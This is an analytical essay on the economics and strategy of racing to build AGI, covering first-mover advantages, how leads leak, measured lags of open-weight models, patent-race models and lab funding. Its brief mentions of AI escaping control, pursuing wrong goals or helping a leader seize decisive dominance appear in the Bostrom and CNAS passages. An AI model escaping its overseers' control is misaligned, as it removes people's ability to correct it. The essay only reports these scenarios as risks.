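No real ratio would stay fixed, because experiments need chips, chips need factories, and even a very clever researcher has to wait for a training run to end. An acceleration could therefore begin and then stall. Still, a lab whose AI can keep research going at full speed without people has clearly reached a milestone that a lab without such AI has not. The AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher is the closest of the definitions above to describing that milestone.

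This finish line would be very hard to judge. The estimate that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast is weak evidence of whether the work could continue without the staff, because a tool can greatly speed up people it can't replace. Better evidence would be in the company's internal records of who had which idea and which experiments needed a human to rescue them. Even the company might not be sure while its researchers were still suggesting ideas and approving experiments. It could find out by having them all stop work for three months to see whether progress slowed, but a lab in a close contest is unlikely to try that until it is already confident of the answer.

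## What the first to succeed would gain, and for how long

The first lab or country to build AGI might gain an enormous amount for a few months, or a modest amount for decades. How long the gain lasts can matter as much as its size, but people often argue about the size without mentioning the duration.

Suppose the winner at first earns π dollars a year more than later arrivals, this advantage fades at a rate δ, and the discount rate is r. On the day of the win, the prize is worth V = π ÷ (r + δ). With π at $100 billion and r at 10%, the prize is worth $1 trillion if the advantage never fades, about $590 billion if it halves every ten years, and about $46 billion if it halves every four months. In the last case there would be little reason to pay a lot to be first, though the world might still do very well because several competitors would soon be selling AGI to everybody.

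### What preserves a lead and what leaks it

In a 1988 article called *First-Mover Advantages*, the business scholars Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery sorted the reasons pioneers stay ahead. A pioneer learns by doing, protects its discoveries with patents or secrecy, buys up scarce inputs before others want them, and wins customers who then find switching inconvenient. Later arrivals, however, save on research and avoid the pioneer's mistakes.

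Patents often fail to keep rivals out for long. The economist Edwin Mansfield and two colleagues studied 48 new products in 1981 and found that imitating one cost about 65% as much as inventing it and took about 70% as long. Rivals had imitated 60% of the patented ones within four years. In a later survey of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals usually knew the details of a new product or process within about a year.

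No patent covers AGI, so an AI lab has to rely on the other protections. Chips are the scarce input, and a lab that reserves them years ahead leaves fewer for others. The American government also restricts their sale to China. Experience with customers may help too. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could train directly on feedback from their users, which a developer who gives a model away may never see.

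Secrets are harder to keep. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1, a model that does better when it has more computing power to think with. OpenAI's announcement included a graph of this effect, and the graph alone made similar models much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek then copied and improved on American training techniques to make its R1 model. If a lab sells access to a model, a rival can also ask the model a very large number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation.

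Employees also carry secrets with them when they move between labs. California, where most of the American labs are, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. In 2025 Meta staffed its superintelligence division partly by hiring researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Governments also spy. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. China could presumably make the same plan.

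Some of these leaks might stop as AI takes over the research. A commenter on the web forum LessWrong, responding to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argued that the number of people with important secrets would then fall to zero, leaving no one to bribe or hire away. That seems right for staff moves and human spies, but distillation would still be possible, since a company that sells its AI has to let customers see what it produces.

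### Starting six months ahead

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a six-month lead is about 7 points, slightly less than the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The table shows what would happen to that lead over two years under made-up assumptions.

| Gap in points | Now | 6 months | 1 year | 18 months | 2 years |
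|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both improve at the same steady rate | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Leader accelerates, follower does the same six months later | 7 | 14 | 28 | 56 | 112 |
| Steady rate, but follower also copies | 7 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Leader accelerates and follower copies | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

In the accelerating case, the leader's AI speeds up its research, doubling the pace of progress every six months. The follower repeats each step six months later. Its lag in time stays the same, but after two years it is 112 points behind, more than four times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A six-month lag is therefore much less reassuring when progress is accelerating than when it is steady.

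A follower that copies also does its own research. Copying removes half of the remaining gap every six months, which cancels the leader's acceleration. If copying removed only a quarter of the gap each time, the gap would still grow by half every six months and reach 35 points after two years. Real copying would be less regular. A wider gap leaves more to copy, but a follower may lack the chips to use what it has copied.

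### How far ahead the leaders are now

Several groups have measured the lead in existing models, though nobody can measure a lead in AGI. The groups mostly compare closed models with open-weight ones, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3. The increase came only from the passage of time, because under this method the lag grows by a day every day until the model's developer, or someone else, releases a better one.

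Epoch AI averages over such ups and downs. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. Because benchmark scores are uncertain, this method can count an open model as having caught up when it still scores slightly lower. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in capability was 8 points, or almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The stricter figure therefore seems a better guide to how much work a follower has left.

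Epoch AI separately found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own benchmarks on DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software and might be expected to favour a low estimate, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag for hacking skills.

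| Source | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model, December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Best American open-weight model (Amazon Ergo), same day | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Mozilla | Open-weight models, by length of task | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Best open-weight model, hacking skills only | 6 to 7 months |
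| Epoch AI | Chinese models, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |

The shorter estimates are probably too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests that anyone can download but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers of open models seem to tune them more heavily to the public tests. Labs also keep some of their best models to themselves, which leaves those models out of all the comparisons.

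A follower may stay four months behind because it is learning from the leader, so these numbers may be a poor guide to what would happen after AGI. If the leader stopped publishing and selling, the follower might fall much further behind, and measurements of released models can't show how far.

A lead of a few months can still be worth having. Interconnects points out that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. A lab that stays four months ahead can keep charging for that lead. This advantage falls far short of world domination, and the lab has to keep paying for research to maintain it.

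### The argument for a decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for a far larger prize in *Superintelligence* (2014). In Bostrom's definition, an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Competing projects to build an important technology usually finish some months or a few years apart.
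2. An AI that is about as good as people at AI research could improve itself, and might become superintelligent within days or weeks.
3. The leader would then have a superintelligence while its nearest rival was still working on the earlier stage.
4. The leader could use it to invent weapons, break into computers and outplan its opponents, and so stop anyone else from finishing.

Nearly everything depends on the speed of the improvement in step 2. If it takes several years, rivals who are three to eight months behind will start their own long before the leader's is complete. There would then be several superintelligences, none very far ahead, though the accelerating row of the table shows that a few months could still mean a large gap in capability.

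Step 4 is also in dispute. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". To dominate a nuclear power, however, the winner would have to neutralise its missiles. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that analysts worry an AI might find every submarine and mobile launcher, or design a missile defence that lets nothing through. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence's efforts. The attacker would have to find all the submarines at once, which is harder than keeping one hidden.

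Forethought considers a winner that outgrows everyone else without threatening anybody. Today's large economies grow at roughly similar rates, so their relative sizes change slowly. After AGI, a country could turn its output into more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output, and its growth could speed up. Forethought illustrates this with a formula in which bigger economies grow faster: Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the size of the economy at the start, t is time in years and k is a constant.

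If two blocs that neither trade with nor copy each other have economies of 60 and 40 units, and k is 0.001, they start out growing at 6% and 4% a year. After 10 years their economies have reached 150 and 67 units, and the larger bloc's share of the total has risen from 60% to 69%. Its share is 86% after 15 years and 98% after 16.5. Soon afterwards the formula gives infinite output, so a real economy would run into some limit first.

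The leader needs more than half of world output for this to work, because otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. But Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%.

The objection Forethought finds most convincing is that other countries would copy the technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could make a lot of money by, for example, telling German workers how to build better robots, but Germany would then have the robots. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban some of its companies' most profitable sales. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large,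 well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. If it succeeded, it might make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

For a single company this would be harder. In Forethought's example, a company with $1 trillion of machines and buildings has nine months to overtake the $400 trillion that everybody else owns before a rival catches up. Its machines would have to double every month. Forethought estimates that just after AGI they would double closer to once a year, although it later added that faster doubling was more plausible if AI research had already accelerated.

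Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, combines copying and acceleration in one model. The technology gap between a leader and a follower grows or shrinks in proportion to its own size, at a rate λ. If λ is −0.14, copying outweighs acceleration and the gap halves about every five years. If λ is +0.5, the highest value Sytsma allows, the gap doubles about every 17 months. The leader can also pull ahead because wide use of its AI provides experience that improves the AI, and because it can spend its extra income on more hardware.

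Sytsma simulated 4,000 contests with randomly chosen settings. In about half, the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In about a fifth, the feedback was too weak to sustain a lead. This share was about the same whether the head start lasted three months or two years.

These shares should not be read as probabilities. Sytsma drew λ evenly from −0.30 to +0.50, so more than 60% of the contests began with the assumption that a lead in technology reinforces itself. Those contests produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. Almost all the others came from leaders reinvesting their income in hardware. This result is more surprising because it shows that a leader could pull far ahead even while its technology was leaking, but it happened in only 80 of the 4,000 runs.

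### "Then what?"

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks supporters of an AI race what the United States would do if it built AGI a year before China. China would then know that AGI was possible, roughly how to build it, and that it needed to hurry. During that year, the United States could sabotage Chinese laboratories by hacking, bomb them, share the technology, or enjoy very fast growth until China had AGI too. Gwern doubts that a government would choose the violent options, and thinks that asking the AGI for a plan would not help if it could only suggest things the government had already refused to do.

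Outgrowing the rival would be peaceful, but a year is too short to increase the leader's share much. In the example with two blocs, the larger one's share rises from 60% to 60.5% in the first year. Even if everything happened ten times as fast, it would reach only 69%.

The United States was in a similar position after its wartime project succeeded in 1945. It was the only country with atomic bombs until the Soviet Union tested one on August 29, 1949. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, had thought the Soviets might need 20 years, partly because he was trying to control the world's supply of good uranium ore. But the Soviets found ore in their own territory and in Eastern Europe. They also had detailed information about the American design from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on it. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government had published an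 official history of the project that left out the design but described the general methods that had worked.

The United States gained less from those four years than one might expect. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviets rejected its terms. A few people, including the mathematician John von Neumann, favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, but President Harry Truman did not attack. The United States had only about 13 bombs in 1947 and 50 in 1948. Its monopoly did not prevent Communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, or the Soviets from blockading West Berlin that June. The Americans responded to the blockade by flying in food and coal. The bomb may have deterred something worse, such as an invasion of Western Europe, but historians can't test this.

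This is good evidence that a government can hold an overwhelming weapon and be unable or unwilling to use it to stay ahead. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because an atomic bomb can't do research or run a factory. CNAS lists five routes by which AGI could shift power between the United States and China:

- economic growth and productive capacity
- influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
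- AI that escapes control or pursues the wrong goals
- political effects that follow from all this

Building AGI first could leave a country weaker than if it had come second, for example if it loses control of the AGI or its voters lose their jobs. CNAS also stresses that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The country would have to find tasks that AGI does well and more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes there may be none.

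If leads are temporary, a country can also prepare to be second for a while. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States resilient enough to get through the transition without an all-out race. It draws on the Cold War, when the superpowers found ways to make their nuclear rivalry more stable. A country that adopts such a plan gives up the largest possible gain from being first, which makes sense only if it doubts that the first to AGI would get that gain.

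### Pioneers that gained little

Being first is also worth little if hardly anyone wants the product. The supersonic airliners Concorde and Tu-144 each reached some milestones before the other, but neither gained much business from it. Airlines had taken options on dozens of Concordes, but the aircraft burned a great deal of fuel, and its sonic boom led countries to ban supersonic flights over land. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options in 1973. Only 14 Concordes entered service, all with British Airways and Air France, the national airlines of the two countries that had paid to develop the aircraft. Boeing dropped out after Congress stopped funding its supersonic airliner in 1971, but it did better than the makers of either aircraft, selling more than 1,500 of its slower 747s.

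In *Pioneer Advantage: Marketing Logic or Marketing Legend?* (1993), the marketing scholars Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis studied about 500 brands in 50 categories of ordinary products. Earlier surveys had found that pioneers held about 30% of their markets, but those surveys covered only surviving companies and often let them decide whether they had been first. Golder and Tellis used old publications to find out who had started each category. They found that almost half of the pioneers had failed, and that pioneers' average market share was 10%. The companies that led early in a market's growth did much better, and had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer.

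AGI is unlikely to lack customers the way Concorde did. The second finding is more relevant, since a fast follower with more money, chips or customers might do better than the first lab to succeed. But we can't learn much from either study about the accelerating case, because the pioneers in soap and video recorders didn't have products that could invent their own successors.

### Using the technology instead of inventing it

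The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain power from a general-purpose technology mainly by spreading it through the whole economy, and less by inventing it or having the best companies in the newest industry. Spreading it takes decades, because people have to learn new skills and rebuild their workplaces around the technology.

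Before the First World War, German companies made nearly nine-tenths of the world's synthetic dyes and led much of chemical science. The United States nevertheless overtook the other industrial powers, which Ding attributes largely to its spreading machine-based manufacturing across many industries. The United States trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who could adapt the machines to produce sewing machines, bicycles or cars. In the late 20th century, Japan did very well in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy. It never did, and it was slower than the United States to put computers to use in the rest of its economy.

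Applied to AI, this supports Jan Krikke's warning that the country with the best models may not gain the most from them. In a May 2026 report, the bank JPMorganChase describes the United States and China as making opposite bets, the United States on having the most capable models and China on adoption, scale and building AI into physical systems. CNAS likewise finds that AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but is not the guiding goal that it is in Silicon Valley.

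Ding's history is persuasive about AI that people have to learn to use, but it is harder to apply to AGI, which by definition could do much of the engineers' work of adapting a technology to each factory and office. Adoption might then take years instead of decades, and a shortage of skilled people would hold a country back less. Countries would still need power stations, chips, machines, and laws that let people use the AI. A country with such laws and plenty of power stations, chips and machines might gain more from AGI it bought or copied six months late than the inventor gained from being first.

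## How effort depends on the number of rivals and who is ahead

How much a lab will spend to be first depends on the size of the prize, how many rivals it has, and whether they are ahead of it. Economists have studied this question since the 1970s, mostly with patents in mind. In their simplest models, chance decides which lab makes the breakthrough first, and a lab that spends more has better odds.

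### The basic race

A lab's hazard rate, h, is its chance of succeeding per year, given that it has not succeeded yet. At h = 0.18, for example, a lab has about a 16% chance of succeeding in its first year. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, built a race out of such chances, and Lee and Wilde (1980) revised it a year later under the same title. In their version, each lab pays c(h) a year for research until somebody succeeds. The winner gets a prize worth V on that day and the others get nothing. If H is the sum of all the labs' hazard rates and r is the discount rate, a lab's place in the race is worth

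W = (hV − c(h)) ÷ (r + H).

The numerator is what the lab expects to win each year minus what it spends. The denominator accounts for discounting and the chance that somebody ends the race.

At the best h, the derivative of W is zero, so (V − c′(h))(r + H) = hV − c(h). Dividing both sides by r + H gives c′(h) = V − W. A lab that succeeds gains the prize, worth V, but gives up its place in the race, worth W, so it should add effort until the marginal cost equals the difference. A busier rival lowers W, which increases the gain from success, so the lab works harder too.

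Suppose the prize is $100 billion, the discount rate is 5%, and a lab with hazard rate h spends 200h² billion dollars a year on research, so doubling the hazard rate quadruples the cost. With two identical labs, the rule becomes 600h² − 80h − 5 = 0, so each lab chooses an h of about 0.18 and spends $6.5 billion a year. The first success takes 2.8 years on average, and the two labs' positions in the race are worth a combined $56 billion.

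If the labs instead agreed on the pace that was best for them jointly, each would choose a pace of about 0.09 and spend $1.6 billion a year. Success would take 5.6 years, and their places in the race would be worth a combined $64 billion. Racing brings the prize forward, which raises its present value from $78 billion to $88 billion, but it also raises the present value of research spending from $14 billion to $32 billion.

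The agreement would be hard to keep. Each lab's place is worth $32 billion under the agreement. If one lab stuck to 0.09, the other could raise the value of its place to $36 billion by speeding up to 0.16, which would leave the slower lab with $25 billion.

The table repeats the calculation for different numbers of labs, with money in billions of dollars.

| Labs | Each lab's spending per year | Average wait | Each lab's expected total spending | Joint value if they race | Joint value if they coordinate |
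|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 8.6 years | 23 | 54 | 54 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 2.8 years | 18 | 56 | 64 |
| 3 | 8.4 | 1.6 years | 14 | 55 | 70 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 0.9 years | 9 | 53 | 75 |

Coordination becomes more valuable as more labs join. This is because several labs each making a moderate effort can reach a given total hazard rate at a lower cost than one lab working as hard as it can, but they lose this saving if they race.

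Loury assumed that each lab pays for all its research at the start, and found that each one spends less as rivals join, although the first success still comes sooner. Lee and Wilde assumed that labs pay each year until the race ends, and found that each one spends more per year as rivals join. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, points out that comparing these two results is misleading, because a lab can spend more per year but less in total if the race ends sooner. That happens in the table, where each lab's yearly spending rises from $2.7 billion to $10 billion while its expected total falls from $23 billion to $9 billion. AI labs pay in both ways, since they can stop paying researchers when a race ends but may still owe money on long contracts for chips.

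Loury also found that too many firms enter. Suppose each lab in the example must spend $10 billion to set up. Five labs will enter, because being in the race is worth slightly more than $10 billion to each lab when there are five and less than that when there are six. After setup costs, the five expect to keep about $3 billion in total, whereas two labs working together would have kept $44 billion.

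### When the hurry is worth it

Society can still gain from a race in which the labs lose money. The calculations so far include only what the labs earn, but customers usually get a large part of an invention's benefit. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948.

Suppose society, including the winning lab, gains S on the day of success. In the example with two labs, the race is better than the coordinated pace if S is more than about $183 billion, which is less than twice the winner's prize. If S is more than about $330 billion, even the race is too slow. Loury's conclusion that rivals spend more than is good for society therefore depends on leaving out benefits that the winner can't collect. These calculations leave out the possibility that hurrying raises everyone's risk of disaster.

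They also assume that the labs' luck is independent, so adding a second lab with the same hazard rate halves the expected wait. This is doubtful for AI, because the frontier labs use similar methods and may all run into the same hidden limit. Vickers found that as rivals' luck becomes more alike, fewer of them stay active, and under some conditions those that remain work harder. In the extreme case, where both labs need the same amount of work to succeed, the lab that does slightly more wins for certain, and the race becomes more like an auction.

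### A small head start

In the models of Loury and of Lee and Wilde, no lab can be ahead. A lab that has worked for ten years is no more likely to succeed tomorrow than one that opened today and spends the same amount. Vickers says these are not really models of races, because "in races past efforts do matter".

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) model labs whose hazard rates rise with the time they have worked. Each lab either works at a fixed pace or quits for good. Research is profitable for one lab working alone, but not for two labs that both carry on to the end. Under these conditions, a lab with any head start can drive its rival out.

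Suppose the prize is again $100 billion and the discount rate 5%. Research costs $11 billion a year, and each year of work adds four percentage points to a lab's hazard rate. A lab with no rival expects to make about $17 billion. If two labs start together and neither ever quits, each expects to lose about $2 billion.

After about 11 weeks of work, a lab has enough experience to expect a profit from continuing, even against a rival. If one lab starts a week early, it reaches that point first and will not quit afterwards. The other lab would still lose money by continuing, so it has to give up. It can work this out on its first day, so it never starts and saves itself 10 weeks of research, although it would have had almost an even chance of winning.

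This result depends on the follower being unable to overtake the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues also considered research in two stages, in which a lab must make a preliminary discovery before it can work on the final one. A lab that is behind in the first stage may get lucky and finish it first, which makes it the favourite. If this leapfrogging, as economists call it, is likely enough, the follower stays in the race. In these models, a follower with a good chance of a lucky win still drops out if it has no hope of becoming the favourite. A delay in learning about each other's progress can also keep the follower in, because the follower may catch up before the leader responds.

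Sometimes the lab that is ahead gives up. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) studies a race without luck and finds that the winner often behaves as if it had no rival. Who wins depends on how far each side has to go, how much it values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it works. A government that cares a great deal about being first might therefore cause a company that is slightly ahead to give up.

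### Leaders, followers and ties

Assuming a fixed pace makes proofs easier, but in real research a lab that falls behind can hire people or cut its budget. In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1985) divided Lee and Wilde's race, in which labs choose their effort, into two equally hard stages. Each lab knows which stage the other has reached.

With the same prize, discount rate and cost formula as in the first example, the race goes like this:

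| Position | Gain from the next success | Spending per year |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the first stage | $34 billion | $1.4 billion each |
| Leader, one stage ahead | $53 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Follower, one stage behind | $24 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Both in the last stage | $72 billion | $6.5 billion each |

A lab's effort depends on how much better off it would be after its next success. The leader's next success wins the whole prize, while the follower's only brings it level, with another stage to complete against a rival working as hard as it can. So the follower cuts its budget, and the leader has about an 84% chance of winning. If the follower does catch up, both labs spend much more, because the next lab to succeed wins the whole prize and leaves the other with nothing.

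Grossman and Shapiro proved that in their model the leader always outspends the follower and that both speed up if the follower draws level. How the labs respond when one first goes ahead depends on the details of the model. They tried a wide range of values and found no case in which the lab that fell behind then worked harder, though in principle it can happen. Followers were most likely to quit when the fixed costs of staying in were high or the prize was small. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, studied a race with more steps and also found that the leader worked harder than the follower and that efforts rose as the gap narrowed.

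This picture depends on how knowledge builds up. In these models, a lab that reaches a new stage starts that stage from scratch, and ten years of past work on it raise the lab's chance of finishing soon no more than ten minutes would. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) lets the hazard rate depend on present effort and on what the lab has learned so far. In the simplest form, the hazard rate is h = λu + γz, where u is present effort, z is the stock of knowledge, and λ and γ measure how much each contributes.

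The result is nearly the reverse, because a lab with a large stock of knowledge already has a good chance of success and can ease off. The lab that is behind has less knowledge to rely on, and eventually works harder than the leader. The contest is also not necessarily fiercest when the two are level. Doraszelski thought this fitted some real contests better. In 2000, for example, a small company called Transmeta unveiled a very low-power computer chip, and Intel promised to match it by the middle of the following year instead of giving up.

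An AI lab could plausibly be in either position. If it has already run most of the experiments needed for the next breakthrough, it may relax a little while a rival hurries to repeat them. If the next breakthrough would end the contest, it has a strong reason to keep working hard.

### Races with no last step

Reiko Aoki in 1991 and Johannes Hörner in 2004 studied races with no final breakthrough, in which firms keep innovating to get ahead or stay ahead. Because there is no finish line, the firms' effort depends on the gap between them.

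Suppose a company that is ahead earns $10 billion a year and one that is behind earns nothing. When they are level, competition holds each to $3 billion. A breakthrough moves a company up one step, and being more than two steps ahead brings no further advantage. Research costs and the discount rate are the same as before.

When the companies are level, each spends about $6.6 billion a year on research, more than twice what it earns. When one is a step ahead, it spends $3.2 billion and its rival spends $1.9 billion. The leader's next breakthrough would not raise its income, but it would make its lead safer, because a rival two steps behind spends only about $0.1 billion a year. Once the leader is two steps ahead, it stops research until the rival gets closer.

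In this example, it can be sensible for the companies to lose money for years, because each is paying for a chance to lead. A leader that slips back into a tie loses $7 billion a year, while a follower that catches up gains only $3 billion. This helps explain why Vickers, studying a series of patent races, found that fierce competition for customers tended to make one firm increasingly dominant, while milder competition let the lead change hands. Under fierce competition, a tie was so unprofitable that the leader had much more to lose from one than the follower had to gain.

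Today's contest between AI labs looks more like a series of races than a race for a single patent. A lab with the best model earns more for a few months and then has to do it again. What it learns also reaches its rivals quickly, so a follower can become the favourite without repeating all of the leader's work. This is a good reason to doubt that a small head start would drive anyone out. Labs in third or fourth place also have their own customers, which gives them another reason to stay in the race.

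The contest could change near the point where AI can do research without people. If being ahead then helps a lab get further ahead, as it did in many of Sytsma's simulations, that step would work like the last stage of Grossman and Shapiro's race. Labs that were level just before it would spend the most, and a lab that fell clearly behind would have good reason to cut its research budget and look for a partner. This assumes that labs know where they stand relative to each other and can pay for as much research as they want, which may not be true.

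### How people race in a laboratory

*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) used a simple version of a technology race, in which 94 paid volunteers in Montreal played 470 races in pairs. The first player to collect 16 points won five Canadian dollars. In each round, a player could buy no points, one point for five cents or two points for 20 cents. If both players bought points, each got an extra one free, to represent what rivals learn from each other. Some pairs started level, and in others one player had a head start of two or four points.

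The game is similar to Fudenberg and colleagues' race, and perfectly calculating players would behave in much the same way. A player two or more points behind would stop buying at once, and the leader would then buy just one point a round until the finish. Tied players would both keep buying two points a round.

The volunteers behaved a bit like this. In the longer races, which began with at least one player on zero, tied players bought an average of 1.65 points a round, leaders 1.47 and followers 0.84. The order was the same in the shorter races. Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time.

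But the followers gave up much less often than they should have. When they were two points behind, they stopped buying in only 21% of rounds and bought two points in 61%. Even when they were four points behind, they stopped only about half the time. Leaders responded by spending more to stay in front.

In the longer races with a two-point head start, pairs of players lost about 20% of the best joint payoff available, though in theory they should have lost nothing. In the longer races that began level, they lost 27%, less than the 38% that perfectly calculating players would have lost. One player often got ahead by chance, and the contest then became less intense. Players also moved closer to the theory with practice, but that might not help much in a contest that happens only once.

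Experiments with other race games gave mixed results. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested Harris and Vickers's model on 36 people. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and the races did not turn into near-monopolies as the gap widened. Kassab and Xie also describe a 2010 experiment by Breitmoser and colleagues on endless races, in which players responded less to changes in costs and rewards than they should have. In a 2018 experiment by Aghion and colleagues, tougher competition for customers made players who were level invest more and players who were behind invest less.

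Rivals who are level seem to compete hard, and those who are far behind give up, but much later than theory predicts. A volunteer in an experiment risks only 20 cents a round by staying in. The head of a lab risks far more, but also has a career and a reputation tied to the project, so it isn't obvious which of them would quit sooner.

### How firms race outside it

Evidence from real industries is harder to get because companies rarely publish what they spend on each project. In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, Lerner (1997) studied the disk drive industry, where outsiders could easily see who was ahead. The company whose drives packed in the most data could take much of the others' business, according to *Is AI like disk drives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Lerner found that firms behind the leader innovated more than the leader. This is the opposite of what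 happens in Grossman and Shapiro's race, but it fits Reinganum's argument that a firm with a profitable product has less reason to hurry. The effect was weaker where rivalry probably mattered less, such as among firms that made drives for their own computers.

Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, looked for races throughout the American patent system. Patent applications usually stay secret for 18 months, so two companies can apply for the same invention without knowing about each other. An examiner eventually rejects the overlapping parts of the later application, citing the earlier one. Thompson and Kuhn used these rejections to find pairs of applications filed at nearly the same time for the same idea. They concluded that 10–11% of patents had been in a race and that races were especially common in information technology.

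The method misses every race in which a competitor dropped out before applying. If small head starts usually drove followers away, Thompson and Kuhn would have found hardly any races, so their figure shows that many followers keep going, but it doesn't measure how many gave up. It may also include coincidences, in which companies reached the same idea without thinking about each other.

Winning modestly increased later research on the subject. Winners were 11% more likely than losers to do any, and did 14% more in total. Thompson and Kuhn could not detect any effect on a company's overall profits or research spending, partly because the largest companies win and lose many such races in roughly equal numbers. A frontier lab competes in fewer races, so losing an important one could hurt it more.

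The closest look at whether rivals respond to each other comes from the drug industry, which people often cited as a prime example of racing. Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing To Invest?*, obtained internal records of spending on individual research programmes at ten large firms, covering more than 17 years. This let them check whether one firm spent more on a type of drug when its rivals did.

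The study found only a very weak link between rivals' levels of spending, and this link did not hold up once the analysis accounted for how promising each field was at the time. It found no link between changes in one firm's spending and changes in its rivals'. A firm's research tended to become more productive when its rivals made discoveries, which suggests that the firms were learning from one another more than they were using up a fixed stock of possible discoveries.

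These results count against a simple race in which each firm responds to its rivals' spending by spending more. Cockburn and Henderson admit that the results don't rule out strategic behavior, because there are so many race models that almost any pattern of spending fits one of them. The records also covered only the search for promising drugs, and firms may compete differently once they start testing a drug on patients.

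If all five of the large American AI labs increase their research spending in the same year, they may be responding to one another, or each may have found independently that bigger models work better. Economists couldn't distinguish these cases from total budgets alone. They would need to know what each lab spent on each line of research and when it learned what the others were doing.

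## How a product that does not exist is paid for

In the simplest race models, a lab spends whatever the prize justifies, but a real lab has to get the money from somewhere. Google can draw on its advertising profits, while most of its rivals need outside investors. Unlike a bank lending to a bakery, these investors can't inspect the product, because there isn't one. They also can't easily tell how well the researchers are working, since two years of failed experiments may look much the same whether the team is close to a discovery or far from one.

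Safe Superintelligence, or SSI, is an extreme case. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with two partners. As Hetzner (2024) reported at the time, they called superintelligence their entire product roadmap. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) lists three rounds of investment since then:

- $1 billion in September 2024, at a valuation of $5 billion
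- $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion
- $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia in July 2026, at an unknown valuation

The $5 billion figure comes from press reports. Neither company disclosed the amount, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). SSI employs about 50 people and had released no model, product or paper by November 25, 2026.

Investors often deal with this kind of uncertainty by paying in instalments and checking progress in between. Amazon, for example, attached conditions to most of its money for OpenAI. Nvidia may have seen SSI's results in private, while outsiders got a post saying, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling." A rumoured model launch in August never happened, and FutureSearch gives a 40% chance that SSI will still have published nothing by the end of 2028.

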